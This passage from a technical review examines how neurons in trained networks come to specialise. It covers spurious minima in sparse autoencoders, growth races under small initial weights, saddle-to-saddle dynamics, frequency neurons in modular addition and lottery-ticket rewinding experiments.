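They also proved that two networks with the same objective will agree in the limit of unlimited data if their samples represent the same data, training reaches the best solution, and that solution is unique apart from the order of the neurons. The last two conditions are doubtful. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that seed-dependent features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in groups of directions that recur across runs. This suggests that different runs often describe the same small space with different axes.

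### Spurious minima

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2025) shows how both conditions can fail. Tang, Saini and colleagues studied networks with separate input and output weights and no adjustable thresholds. They approximated the loss by considering one feature at a time, which is accurate when features are so rare that an average input contains at most one. They found that some networks bring this approximate loss to zero without any neuron aligned with a true feature, because the output weights can compensate for misaligned input weights.

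Training may also stop at a worse solution. Their example has two perpendicular features and two neurons. The first neuron has an input weight of 1 on both features and output weights of ½ and ½, while the second never fires. When either feature appears alone, the network outputs ½ for both. The squared error is ½ for each feature and 1 in total. Two singleton neurons would reduce it to zero, but the gradient is already zero for both the input and output weights.

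Tang and colleagues prove that such points are widespread. For any division of features among neurons that the network can represent, if at least one neuron gets several features, some solution with that division has a positive loss that no small change to the input weights alone or the output weights alone can reduce. They call this solution a partial minimum, because changing both sets of weights together might still lower the loss. In the two-feature example, changing both sets can't lower the loss while the second neuron stays silent. The active neuron could shift towards either feature, as in the one-neuron autoencoder described earlier, but the total error would remain 1.

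The existence of these points doesn't show how often training stops at them. Tang and colleagues tested several methods on synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and 16,000 neurons. TopK recovered 85 per cent of the features at a cosine similarity above 0.95, while a ReLU network with an L1 penalty recovered none. An average input contained about ten features, so the one-feature approximation doesn't strictly apply. Fixing some neurons in advance to known feature directions raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features to 88 per cent. On Llama 3.1 8B, giving idle neurons new weights during training lowered the final loss, which suggests that idle neurons had been limiting the network's performance.

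Firing-rate control might help in the two-feature example, because the first neuron fires twice as often as either feature occurs and the second never fires. If the target rate were one feature's frequency, the algorithm would raise the first neuron's threshold. But lowering the second neuron's threshold to zero, the minimum allowed, wouldn't make it fire if its input weights were all zero, so it would also need new weights.

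## Small initial weights: well-aligned neurons grow first and slow the rest

Many of the proofs so far use initial weights so small that each neuron specialises almost independently of the others. This changes once some neurons are large enough to reduce the error, because the others then have less error to learn from. Pinson (2026), in *It’s not a Lottery, it’s a Race*, argues that the neurons best aligned with a useful direction grow and solve the task first, which slows the rest.

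### Shared target directions

Pinson studied networks with one hidden ReLU layer that sort inputs into two classes. Each class has its own output, so every hidden neuron has two outgoing weights. The thresholds start at zero and training adjusts them.

A ReLU neuron learns only from the inputs on which it fires. Early in training, the network's error has the same size on all of these. The neuron's outgoing weights soon settle into a pattern that raises the output for one class and lowers the output for the other by the same amount. If the neuron supports class 1, its incoming weights then turn towards

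(sum of the class 1 inputs on which it fires) − (sum of the class 2 inputs on which it fires).

Neurons that initially point in similar directions fire on similar inputs, so they have similar targets. As they turn, the sets of inputs they fire on become more alike. Pinson conjectures that such a group comes to share one target before the loss falls.

Pinson calls neurons that align with these targets monosemantic, but a target can contain many features. On Allen-Zhu and Li's data, for example, neurons without thresholds would all align with Mw*, the direction that combines every feature, so none would be a singleton neuron. Whether alignment produces singleton neurons therefore depends on the targets, which in turn depend on the data and the thresholds.

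### How alignment affects growth

Let u be the length of a neuron's incoming weight vector, v the length of its outgoing one, and δ the angle between the incoming weights and their target. While the error is constant,

du/dt = g · v · cos δ and dv/dt = g · u · cos δ,

where g depends on the step size and the length of the target vector. Pinson measures a neuron's size by the product s = uv, which grows at the rate g(u² + v²)cos δ. If u and v are equal, this is 2g · s · cos δ. Writing r for 2g and treating the angle as constant gives

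s(t) = s(0) · e^(r t cos δ).

Pinson's version leaves out the factor of 2, which changes the rate but not the form. If two neurons start at the same size with angles a and b, the ratio of their sizes is

e^(r t (cos a − cos b)).

Suppose the angles are 20 and 60 degrees, with cosines of 0.94 and 0.5. By the time the first neuron has grown a thousandfold, the second has grown about 40-fold, so the first is 25 times as large.

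This calculation overstates the advantage, because the neurons also turn as they grow. With a fixed target, the equations for the weights are linear and can be solved exactly. If u and v start equal, both neurons soon point at the target and grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them levels off at about 1.7 instead of reaching 25. Pinson treats the angle as constant because neurons near their target turn slowly, but the cosines hardly differ there. With angles fixed at 5 and 15 degrees, thousandfold growth would give the first neuron a lead of only 23 per cent.

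Initial alignment can still matter a great deal if the outgoing weights start out much smaller than the incoming ones. The final ratio is then

((cos a + k) / (cos b + k))²,

where k is the initial value of v/u. A neuron with 1,024 incoming and two outgoing weights, all drawn from the same distribution, has a k of about 0.04. If one such neuron starts 60 degrees from the target and another 85 degrees from it, the first ends up about 17 times as large. This advantage comes from the initial angles and is bounded, so it doesn't keep growing exponentially for as long as the loss stays high.

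Eventually the larger neurons reduce the error, which shortens the target vector and lowers g for every neuron in the group. They all slow by the same factor, so the largest neurons keep their lead. The smaller neurons stay small because the group has already solved its part of the task.

This competition differs from the selection in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof, where the threshold determines which features a neuron can learn. Pinson mainly explains which of several neurons with the same target becomes large. Despite the paper's title, the random initial weights still play a major role, as they do in the lottery picture.

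### Why the start predicts only part of the outcome

A neuron's initial angle doesn't fully determine its final size, partly because its target moves. In the first training steps, the neuron turns and begins to fire on different inputs, which changes its target. Once the loss has fallen, the thresholds change too, and the errors are no longer equal across inputs. The target at first depends only on the average input in each class, but later also depends on how the inputs vary around that average. A neuron that started far from the original target may be close to the new one and catch up.

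Groups of neurons also learn at different speeds. A group's speed depends on the length of its target vector, which is greater when the inputs are longer or more numerous. Someone who ranked all neurons by size early in training might therefore dismiss an entire slow group that the network will need later.

Pinson shows this on a small task with four clusters of inputs, two in each class, where no straight line separates the classes. Each cluster centre has a different length. The loss fell in four separate drops, and the neurons formed four groups that finished aligning one after another, each just before a drop. Groups that handled shorter inputs took longer to align. On this simple task, the neurons kept their directions after the drops.

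### From 250 neurons to 150

Pinson also trained a network of 250 neurons on grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. The first experiment used very small initial weights and 200 training images. The loss stayed flat at first and then fell, and many neurons turned towards shared directions. A neuron's initial alignment predicted its final size fairly well, and its alignment after 500 steps predicted it very well.

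Neurons that point in exactly the same direction can be merged without changing the network's output. Pinson merged neurons with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999, which left 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1 per cent. But 150 neurons is still a lot for 200 images, so the result doesn't show that the neurons learned features shared by many images.

The effect was weaker under more ordinary conditions:

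| Initial weights | Training images | Flat period before the loss fell | Merging aligned neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| very small | 200 | long | 150 neurons left, loss up 0.1% |
| standard deviation 0.01 | 200 | none | not possible without affecting the loss |
| standard deviation 0.01 | 2,000 | not reported | not possible without affecting the loss |

In the third experiment, which used more images, the neurons aligned more strongly than in the second, but the link between alignment and growth was less clear. Pinson suggests that a more complex task needs more directions, so fewer neurons compete for each one. The third experiment also used larger batches, so the number of images may not be the only reason for the difference. The paper mistakenly calls the third network underparameterised, meaning that it has fewer parameters than training examples. Its 250 neurons have 1,024 inputs each,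 which gives about 256,000 weights.

In all three experiments, early alignment still helped predict which neurons would become large. But as with Allen-Zhu and Li's image classifiers, we can't tell whether any of the large neurons were singletons.

### One new neuron at each drop

Pinson's argument relies on several approximations. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, proved a more exact result for a simpler task. The n training inputs are perpendicular unit vectors, and the network must learn a separate number for each. If each input is a single feature at full strength, this is the sparse coding model without noise.

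The neurons have no thresholds. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights start at the same small size α, and the sign of its outgoing weight never changes. Because the inputs are perpendicular, learning from one input doesn't affect the neuron's response to another. A neuron that starts inactive on an input therefore stays inactive on it, so its random initial weights limit which inputs it can learn.

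Town and colleagues proved that as α approaches zero, the loss alternates between long plateaus and sudden drops. During a plateau, every neuron is still tiny but turns quickly towards a target of its own. The target is the sum of the inputs that meet three conditions, each multiplied by its label:

- The neuron was active on the input at the start.
- The label has the same sign as the neuron's outgoing weight.
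- The network has not yet fitted the input.

The neuron then grows exponentially at a rate proportional to the length of this sum. The first neuron to reach ordinary size fits all the inputs in its target at once, which causes the drop. The remaining neurons keep the size they have already reached and turn towards what remains of their own targets.

For example, suppose six inputs all have a label of 1, and three neurons with positive outgoing weights start out active on different subsets of them. If all the labels are 1, the growth rate is proportional to the square root of the number of inputs left in the target. Measured in units of n · ln(1/α), the neurons activate at these times:

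| Neuron | Inputs on which it starts active | Time of activation | Inputs it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.50 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 3, 4, 5 | 0.63 | 5 |
| C | 5, 6 | 0.74 | 6 |

Neuron A has the longest target and activates first. Neuron B then has only input 5 left to learn, while C has two inputs left and grows faster. B still activates before C because it grew more during the first plateau. Neurons B and C become singleton neurons only because other neurons have already fitted the rest of their inputs.

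Neurons generally align with combinations of inputs. Each new neuron fits roughly half of the remaining inputs whose labels have its sign. With 1,000 inputs, half of them positive, the first positive neuron fits about 250 and the next about 125. Only the last few neurons are likely to have a single input left to fit.

The theorem requires

ln n / ln(4/3) ≲ m ≪ 2^(n/2).

The lower limit ensures that some neuron can learn each input. A neuron starts active on a given input with probability ½, and its outgoing weight has the right sign with probability ½, so it is unsuitable for that input with probability ¾. The chance that at least one input has no suitable neuron is at most n(¾)^m. For 1,000 inputs, the lower limit is 24 neurons, and 35 neurons reduce this chance to below 5 per cent.

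The upper limit ensures that no two neurons start with the same set of inputs to learn. The paper's probability bound suggests a limit nearer 2^(n/4), but for 1,000 inputs both numbers are astronomically large. The theorem therefore covers a network with ten neurons per feature, and even in that network the first neurons combine hundreds of features. With exponentially many neurons, one is likely to start active on every positive input and another on every negative input. Earlier work showed that these two neurons then fit all the inputs. Without thresholds, extra width can therefore increase mixing instead of improving coverage.

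Town and colleagues also trained six neurons on 64 perpendicular inputs, starting from small weights. The loss dropped at the times their procedure had predicted from the initial weights alone.

### Dormant and active neurons

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe a similar process for a wider range of two-layer networks. They divide the neurons into dormant ones, which are too small to affect the output, and active ones. Their method approximates training by repeating two steps:

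1. Each dormant neuron changes direction to increase its utility, which is the average product of its output and the network's remaining error. It also grows at a rate that depends on its utility. The step ends when one neuron reaches a set size and becomes active.
2. All the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and with it the utility of every dormant neuron.

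An active neuron can become dormant again if its weights return to near zero in the second step. Kunin and colleagues proved that, as the initial weights approach zero, the method matches gradient descent with tiny steps in diagonal linear networks, where each neuron handles one input coordinate. For other networks, their evidence is experiments and the method's agreement with earlier results.

The utility also helps to explain why neurons average features in some networks and separate them in others. The following calculation is not in their paper. Suppose each input contains one feature at strength 1, all labels are 1, and a neuron's incoming weights have length 1. The neuron can point along one feature or spread its weight equally over several. Apart from a shared constant, its utility is then the sum of its responses to those features:

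| Neuron's response | One feature | Two features | Four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU without a threshold | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Squared ReLU | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cubed ReLU | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| ReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

Without a threshold, a ReLU neuron has a higher utility when it combines features, as in Town and colleagues' theorem. A cubed response favours a single feature, and a squared response is the boundary between the two cases. This agrees with Min and Vidal's result that neurons separate clusters when the power is above 2. A high enough threshold also favours a single feature. However, the table shows only which direction is best. A neuron with tiny random weights may be too far from any feature to pass the threshold, and then it has no gradient to follow.

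The account also has limits on real data. When Kunin and colleagues trained ReLU networks of different widths on a subset of CIFAR-10 images, the loss fell smoothly even though the initial weights were extremely small. They suggest that many neurons may have become active in quick succession, making the separate drops in loss hard to distinguish, but acknowledge that the method may not apply to such tasks.

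### Plateaus without specialised neurons

During each plateau, the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but moving in some directions would still lower the loss. Researchers therefore call this pattern saddle-to-saddle dynamics. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) shows why wide networks have so many saddle points. If a narrow network has a solution with zero gradient, a wider network can represent the same solution by copying a neuron and splitting its outgoing weight between the copies. If neurons with zero weights always output zero, the wider network can also leave its extra neurons' weights at zero. In both cases the gradient is still zero, but the extra neurons usually make it possible to reduce the loss further.

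A loss curve with several drops doesn't show that individual neurons have specialised. In a linear network, the drops come from differences in the data, because training strengthens the most strongly predictive direction first. All the neurons help represent each direction, so a single neuron may contain a mixture of every direction learned so far. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives the timing for small initial weights. A direction of strength σ in the data appears at a time proportional to 1/(2σ), so one twice as strong appears in half the time.

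If a neuron's response depends on the square of its incoming weights, one neuron at a time can outgrow the others. Zhang and colleagues explain that the weights then grow faster than exponentially, so a small initial lead becomes a large one, as under the cubic law described earlier. Here the lead is of one whole neuron over another, even if every direction in the data is equally strong.

The two mechanisms also respond differently to changes in the network and the data. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, making all directions equally strong removed every plateau except the first in a linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in a simplified attention network with squared responses. Adding units had little effect in the linear network but shortened the plateaus in the attention network, because the largest initial values were closer together. Larger initial weights shortened the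 plateaus in both.

ReLU networks don't fit neatly into either group. In Zhang and colleagues' small example, many ReLU neurons first gathered along one direction and later along two, so the network behaved as if it had one neuron and then two. This fits Pinson's account of mergeable neurons, but again the shared direction need not be a single feature.

In 2025, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* described it as an open problem to prove that these dynamics continue throughout training, especially in deeper networks. Town and colleagues have since proved this for two-layer ReLU networks with perpendicular inputs. Deeper networks often show similar plateaus in experiments, but neither this theorem nor Zhang and colleagues' detailed analysis of learning covers such networks.

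### Single-frequency neurons in modular addition

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so with a modulus of 23, 15 + 12 equals 4. Networks often use waves to solve this task. A list of 23 weights, one for each number, can be written as a constant plus waves of 11 frequencies. A neuron whose weights follow one of these waves is similar to a singleton neuron, with a frequency in place of a feature.

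He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained 512 ReLU neurons on all pairs of numbers modulo 23. Every neuron ended up with a single dominant frequency, and together they covered all 11 frequencies. None of the theorems for sparse features guarantees full coverage with almost no mixed or idle neurons for a randomly initialised network of ordinary size.

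To explain this, He and colleagues analysed neurons that square their weighted input. Let α be the size of one frequency in a neuron's incoming weights, β its size in the outgoing weights, and D the mismatch between the positions of the two waves. Early in training, for a modulus of p,

dα/dt ≈ 2p · αβ · cos D and dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D.

The mismatch also shrinks over time, and it shrinks faster when the waves are larger. Growth and alignment therefore speed each other up. If all the frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch comes to dominate the neuron. If their sizes differ, a larger initial size also helps a frequency dominate.

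In these equations, each frequency grows independently of the other frequencies and of the other neurons, although He et al. describe the frequencies as competing. This is closer to the lottery picture than to Pinson's race, because one frequency can get ahead without reducing the error left for the others to correct. The equations apply only while the network's output is close to zero.

In this experiment, all frequencies were equally strong in the data, so the random initial weights determined which frequency each neuron learned. Kunin and colleagues instead encoded the numbers with three waves of strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. Their theory predicts that dormant neurons turn towards the strongest frequency that the network has not yet learned. As predicted, a network of 18 neurons learned the three frequencies from strongest to weakest, and its neurons split into groups by frequency. The estimated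 minimum wait for a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes the wait eight times as long. As in Liao and colleagues' contrastive network, the data can favour some features over others whatever the initial weights.

One neuron per frequency isn't enough for the task, because a single neuron also produces unwanted outputs. These cancel only when several neurons have the same frequency but differently positioned waves. In Kunin and colleagues' analysis, six neurons are enough to represent one frequency fully, so 66 are enough for all 11. The loss also depends on how many frequencies the network covers. When He and colleagues built networks of 128 neurons by hand and restricted the available frequencies, the loss averaged 1.64 with one frequency, 0.029 with four and almost zero with all 11.

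Adding more than two numbers raises the required width rapidly. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) gives a lower bound for two-layer networks that combine k numbers perfectly:

m ≥ (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) · ⌊p/2⌋,

where the last factor is half the modulus, rounded down. For a modulus of 23, this is 66 neurons for two numbers and 1,056 for five.

These neurons specialise for a different reason from those in the sparse coding model. In He and colleagues' encoding, every input contains all 11 frequencies at equal strength, so the neurons can't use thresholds to respond only when their own frequency is present. They separate the frequencies because the task and the squared response make each frequency's growth depend on its own size and alignment. The result shows that neurons can specialise without sparse inputs, but it doesn't predict how many singleton neurons would form with sparse inputs.

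The separation is also less exact with ReLU neurons. When He and colleagues started each neuron on one frequency, small traces appeared at multiples of that frequency. They showed that, up to constants, the push towards the third multiple is about one ninth as strong as the push towards the original frequency, and the push towards the fifth is about one twenty-fifth as strong. Like the dense mixture in Allen-Zhu and Li's classifier, these traces come from training and not only from random initial weights.

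Training on incomplete data can leave larger traces of the weaker frequencies in each neuron. When He and colleagues trained on only 75 per cent of the pairs, the network first memorised those pairs while its neurons still contained several frequencies. Weight decay then removed most of the weaker frequencies, and accuracy on unseen pairs rose.

Later work extends these results to other kinds of composition, such as combining rotations and reflections. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports experiments on a generalised form of modular addition in which each neuron again kept one frequency, and the frequencies were spread almost evenly across the neurons. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single-neuron network doesn't always settle on one frequency. Specialisation on this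 task therefore depends on training conditions, including the network's width and initial weights.

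## Pruning experiments: can the specialised neurons do the task alone?

In proofs that assume training starts from very small weights, a neuron's initial weights largely determine what it can learn. If the same holds in practice, the neurons that end up specialised should be able to learn the task again without the rest of the network. Researchers test this by deleting the other neurons, resetting the specialised ones to their initial weights and retraining them.

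### Rewinding and retraining

Frankle and Carbin introduced this test in 2018 along with the lottery ticket hypothesis. It has four steps:

1. Give a network random initial weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the weights that are smallest after training.
4. Return the remaining weights to their saved values and train them again.

The control network had the same connections but started from new random values. If the rewound network learns better than the control, the initial values must have mattered as well as the choice of connections.

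The initial values mattered a great deal in a small network that classified handwritten digits. With 21 per cent of the weights left, the rewound network learned 2.5 times as fast as the control and was half a percentage point more accurate. It remained at least as accurate as the full network until about 3 per cent of the weights were left, whereas the control fell below the full network's accuracy at 21 per cent.

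Later work weakened this result for larger networks. According to the survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), when researchers trained larger networks with the best step size, the original initial values gave no better final accuracy than random ones.

Deleting individual weights also makes the test hard to interpret, because the choice of deletions can contain much of the solution. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) took a network that had memorised its training examples in modular addition and raised its accuracy on unseen examples to 92 per cent by choosing which weights to delete, leaving the rest unchanged. A rewound network may therefore succeed because the pattern of deletions carries information from the first round of training.

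Pruning whole neurons is a cleaner test of the lottery picture because each surviving neuron is reset to its exact initial weights.

### Five neurons that learn sparse parity

In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), Edelman, Goel and colleagues ran this version on a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of d bits, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of k of these bits, and the network has to learn which ones. "Sparse" refers to the small number of relevant bits, not to the inputs, where every bit is nonzero.

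Parity is hard to learn because partial knowledge doesn't help. If the label depends on five of 50 bits, a learner that knows four of them still can't predict it better than chance. It therefore has to find the right five among about 2.1 million possible sets, with no feedback from partly correct guesses.

Edelman and colleagues trained a network of 100 hidden neurons on 50-bit inputs, of which five bits mattered. Each neuron started with nonzero weights on just two randomly chosen bits. After training, they kept the five neurons with the largest weights, reset those weights to their initial values and retrained the neurons several times with different random seeds. The five neurons performed poorly at first but improved quickly. When they were given new random weights instead, the large majority of runs did not show this improvement.

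The odds of a good start help to explain the difference. The probability that both of a neuron's starting bits are relevant is 0.8 per cent. At least one neuron starts this way in 56 per cent of networks with 100 neurons, but in 4 per cent of networks with five. About 19 of the 100 neurons start with at least one relevant bit, compared with about one in a fresh set of five. Keeping the specialised neurons of a wide network therefore gives the small network starting weights that random initialisation would rarely produce in a network of that size.

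This experiment supports the idea that initial weights determine which neurons are the winners, but these can't all be singleton neurons. If every neuron responded to only one bit, flipping a bit from −1 to +1 would always change the output by the same amount, but in parity the same flip must raise the output for some inputs and lower it for others, depending on the other relevant bits.

Five neurons can solve the task if each of them uses all five relevant bits. Let s be the sum of those bits, which can be −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 or 5. The label is then exactly

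−1 + ReLU(s + 5) − 2ReLU(s + 3) + 2ReLU(s + 1) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 3).

Each ReLU is one neuron with equal weights on the five bits and its own threshold. Every feature set has five members, and coverage is zero. This is one possible solution, and the retrained network may have found another. But the neurons in one of Edelman and colleagues' proofs have the same form. In that proof, a neuron that starts with weight on a few of the relevant bits and no irrelevant ones gains equal weight on all the relevant bits after one training step.

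### Width as parallel search

Edelman and colleagues describe a wide network as many parallel searches. If each neuron starts with equal weights on s of the d input bits, chosen at random, and zero weight on the rest, the chance that those s bits include all k relevant ones is roughly (s/d)^k. When they do, training has to pick out the relevant bits from s candidates instead of d, which takes about s^(k−1) examples instead of d^(k−1).

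A wider network can compensate for a shortage of data. Suppose only four of 100 bits matter, and each neuron starts with weights on ten bits instead of all 100. A neuron whose ten bits include all four that matter needs about a thousandth as many examples. Only about one neuron in 10,000 meets that condition, so the network has to be about 10,000 times as wide.

The experiments showed the same trade-off. In about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000 neurons, wider networks succeeded more often and with fewer examples, even though they could also memorise a small training set more easily. Starting each neuron with weights on two bits worked better than starting with the usual dense random weights.

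### When the head start disappears

An earlier theory predicted that rewinding whole neurons would work. In *Luck Matters*, Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied a "student" network that learns to imitate a smaller "teacher" network. They proved that if the teacher's neurons rarely fire together and some student neurons start close to them, those student neurons converge to the teacher's. In two-layer networks, the outgoing weights of the other student neurons shrink to zero. Rewound winners should therefore converge to the same teacher neurons again, while neurons with fresh random weights would probably start farther from them. However, random neurons in high dimensions rarely start close to any particular direction.

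*Modeling Structured Data Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024) studies restricted Boltzmann machines, networks whose hidden units learn patterns from unlabelled data. The researchers trained a student machine with eight hidden units on data generated by a machine with four patterns. They then kept the four units with the longest weight vectors, reset them to their initial weights and compared them with four new random units. The four kept units had not started close to the patterns.

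The rewound units learned faster at first, but their lead eventually disappeared. The paper attributes this to the training method, which adds noise and so can reach the same solution from different starting points. The winners' initial overlap with the patterns was also small. In this experiment, the initial weights affected how quickly the units learned but not their final performance.

Neurons that can do one task alone after pruning may also serve another, so passing this test doesn't show that they are specialised. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers on two separate groups of parity tasks. They then deleted the neurons that mattered least for the first group and trained the rest a little further, without rewinding their weights. Even when they deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving performance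 on the first group, the network could often recover some of its performance on the second. The overlap between the neurons used for the two groups varied widely across random seeds.

### Boolean clauses: watching a ticket form

In the parity experiment, the researchers compared networks mainly by their error. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) used a task that also lets them track what each neuron is learning. The input is a list of true-or-false variables, which a formula groups into clauses of four. The label is true if all four variables in at least one clause are true.

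A linear embedding first mixes the variables, and a hidden ReLU layer then processes the result. Bebchuk and Shavit combine the embedding with the hidden weights to calculate each neuron's weight on each original variable, the same kind of feature weight as in earlier sections.

A location is one neuron paired with one clause, so it has four feature weights. Training tends to produce two sign patterns, or codes, at these locations:

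- If the neuron's output weight is positive, all four feature weights are positive. The neuron then responds most strongly when the whole clause is true.
- If the output weight is negative, one feature weight is positive and three are negative. The neuron then provides evidence against the clause.

The distance from a location to a code is the number of weights that don't clearly have the right sign. For instance, weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and −0.1 are at distance 1 from the all-positive code. Bebchuk and Shavit count a location as near a code when the distance is at most 1.

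Even a neuron with a single code is not a singleton neuron if each variable counts as a feature, because it has large weights on four variables. It could be a singleton neuron if each clause counted as a feature, but most neurons take part in several clauses. In one set of experiments, networks with 32 hidden neurons ended up with about 105 codes, more than three per neuron.

### Why crowded neurons reject codes

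Many locations that started close to being a code (near-codes) became codes during training. Other near-codes were lost, and some locations became codes without starting as near-codes. The losses occurred mostly at neurons with near-codes for many clauses, and became more likely as the number of near-codes at a neuron increased.

Crowding could be harmful because it can make a neuron fire at the wrong time. Suppose variables are 0 or 1, and a neuron has a threshold of 3 and a weight of 1 on each of the four variables in a clause. It fires only when all four are true. If the neuron also has weights of 1 on the variables in a second clause, two true variables from each clause add up to 4, and it fires although neither clause is true. Moving one clause to another neuron prevents this error.

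Bebchuk and Shavit interpret the losses as competition between features in superposition. Their evidence is correlational because they measured crowding but didn't add or remove codes to see whether the others would survive. The competition here is between clauses for space in the same neuron, unlike Pinson's race, which is between neurons.

### How much the initial weights predict

To measure what a winning subnetwork contains, Bebchuk and Shavit trained a network with 32 hidden neurons and kept half of its first-layer weights, chosen by their estimated effect on the error. They rewound this subnetwork, or ticket, to either the start of training or the tenth epoch, then retrained it. They compared it with a network that kept a random half of the weights and with a narrower network with the same number of weights. The figures are averages over five seeds and three embeddings.

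| Network | First-layer weights | Accuracy | Codes after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, all weights | 256 | 70.7% | 46.3 |
| 32 neurons, random half | 256 | 73.6% | 97.8 |
| 32 neurons, ticket rewound to the start | 256 | 76.7% | 106.9 |
| 32 neurons, ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 256 | 76.9% | 104.5 |
| 32 neurons, all weights | 512 | 77.1% | 105.5 |

Spreading the same number of weights over more neurons helped even when the choice was random. The ticket added about three more percentage points and nearly matched the full network.

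The ticket's advantage was visible before retraining. At the start, about 37 per cent of all locations were near a code in both the ticket and the random half. But among the locations that later became codes, 69 per cent were already near one in the ticket, compared with 55 per cent in the random half. For the ticket rewound to epoch 10, the figure was 79 per cent.

The baseline for these percentages is high because four weights have only 16 possible sign patterns. If the signs were random and weights of any size counted, 31 per cent of locations on neurons with positive output weights would be near their code, as would 69 per cent of those on neurons with negative output weights. Starting near a code clearly improved a location's chances of ending up with one, but about 31 per cent of the ticket's final codes came from locations that had not started near one.

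Bebchuk and Shavit also tried to predict good subnetworks from the start of training or from its first 20 epochs. Their rules ranked locations by how close they were to a code, how fast they were approaching one, or both. Across networks of 16 and 32 neurons, these rules beat established methods that rank individual weights by size or by gradients in most comparisons, on both accuracy and the number of codes recovered. They recovered substantially more codes than the simplest method, which keeps the largest weights at the time of selection, but were only slightly more accurate.

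The comparison favours the new rules, since they use the true clauses and the expected codes, which the established methods don't have. Bebchuk and Shavit partly address this with extra methods that rank individual weights by how well they match the clauses. These also recovered fewer codes than the new rules, which suggests that looking at whole locations helps. The choice of method mattered less in wider networks, and with 128 to 256 neurons all the methods they compared came close to perfect accuracy.

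### The same clause on a different neuron

After retraining from the start, the rewound subnetworks had rebuilt only about 53 per cent of the full network's codes on the same neuron, compared with 20 per cent for the random half. They often rebuilt the same code for the same clause on another neuron. This contradicts a strict version of the lottery picture, in which each neuron has its own ticket and learns the same thing whenever training restarts from the same weights.

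In one run, a neuron would have ended up with codes for four clauses. Retraining moved one of the codes to a different neuron and left the other three in place. Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a ticket preserves a family of compatible codes but does not fix which neuron has which code.

Part of their evidence for this follows from how they counted recovered codes. Subnetworks recovered more codes when a code could appear on any neuron than when it had to appear on its original neuron. But the first count includes every code in the second, and any network that solves the task needs some way to represent each clause. The 53 per cent figure is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed match between neurons and clauses.

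Because the embedding mixes the variables, deleting some of a neuron's weights changes its weight on every variable, so even this figure doesn't show that an intact neuron would learn something else the second time. Suppose a neuron has two weights, 3 and −1, and the embedding makes its weight on one variable their sum, 2, and its weight on another their difference, 4. Deleting the −1 makes both of these feature weights 3, so the second variable no longer has the larger weight. In the run just described, deleting three quarters of the weights and rewinding the rest gave 85.6 per cent accuracy before any retraining, so the pruned neurons started from feature weights that the original neurons never had.

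The ticket's initial weights still mattered. When Bebchuk and Shavit kept its connections but gave them new random weights, it lost part of its advantage over subnetworks chosen by other rules.

### How early the winners are visible

In several settings, the eventual winners stand out well before training ends, but not always at the start. Tian and colleagues ranked student neurons by how closely their activity matched the teacher's, and the final winners already ranked high after the first epoch.

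*Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports a weaker link in sparse autoencoders, whose neurons are closer to the singleton neurons discussed here. It ranks neurons by how pure their responses are. The early ranking's correlation with the final one was 0.16 after 261 training steps and 0.41 after 1,000 steps, or 5 per cent of training. The later figure is high enough to help pick out promising neurons, but it leaves most of the final order unexplained. The result also doesn't show that the neurons ranked highest early on could learn their features alone.

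Pruning can also fail to find a winning subnetwork until late in training. Minegishi and colleagues' networks for modular addition memorised their training examples long before they learned the general rule. Subnetworks selected after the networks had learned the rule learned it quickly when rewound and retrained, but those selected before about 25,000 epochs did not fully generalise. This is consistent with He and colleagues' finding that neurons still mix several frequencies while a network is memorising.

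### The missing test on sparse features

None of these experiments rewinds whole neurons on data from the sparse coding model, where the lottery picture's prediction is clearest. Allen-Zhu and Li's proof identifies the lucky neurons from the initial weights alone, so an experimenter could list them before training and check the list afterwards.

The earlier count for 1,000 features suggests how large the effect could be. With 100,000 neurons, almost every feature has a neuron that is lucky for it alone. An experimenter could keep one such neuron per feature, rewind them and retrain with the same threshold schedule. According to the proof, each should learn its feature again. If the 1,000 neurons had fresh random weights instead, fewer than 10 per cent of features would have a lucky neuron. In practice, the gap between the two networks would probably be smaller, because the cut-off is less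 sharp at this size.

The experimenter would also need to measure the retrained neurons' feature sets as well as the network's accuracy.

The prediction changes if neurons specialise because of what other neurons have already learned. In the example from Town and colleagues' theorem, neuron B ended up with only input 5 because neuron A had already fitted inputs 3 and 4. If the experimenter deleted neuron A and rewound the other two, neuron B would fit all three inputs and no longer be a singleton neuron. This experiment could therefore show whether a neuron specialises because of its own initial weights or because of the other neurons.
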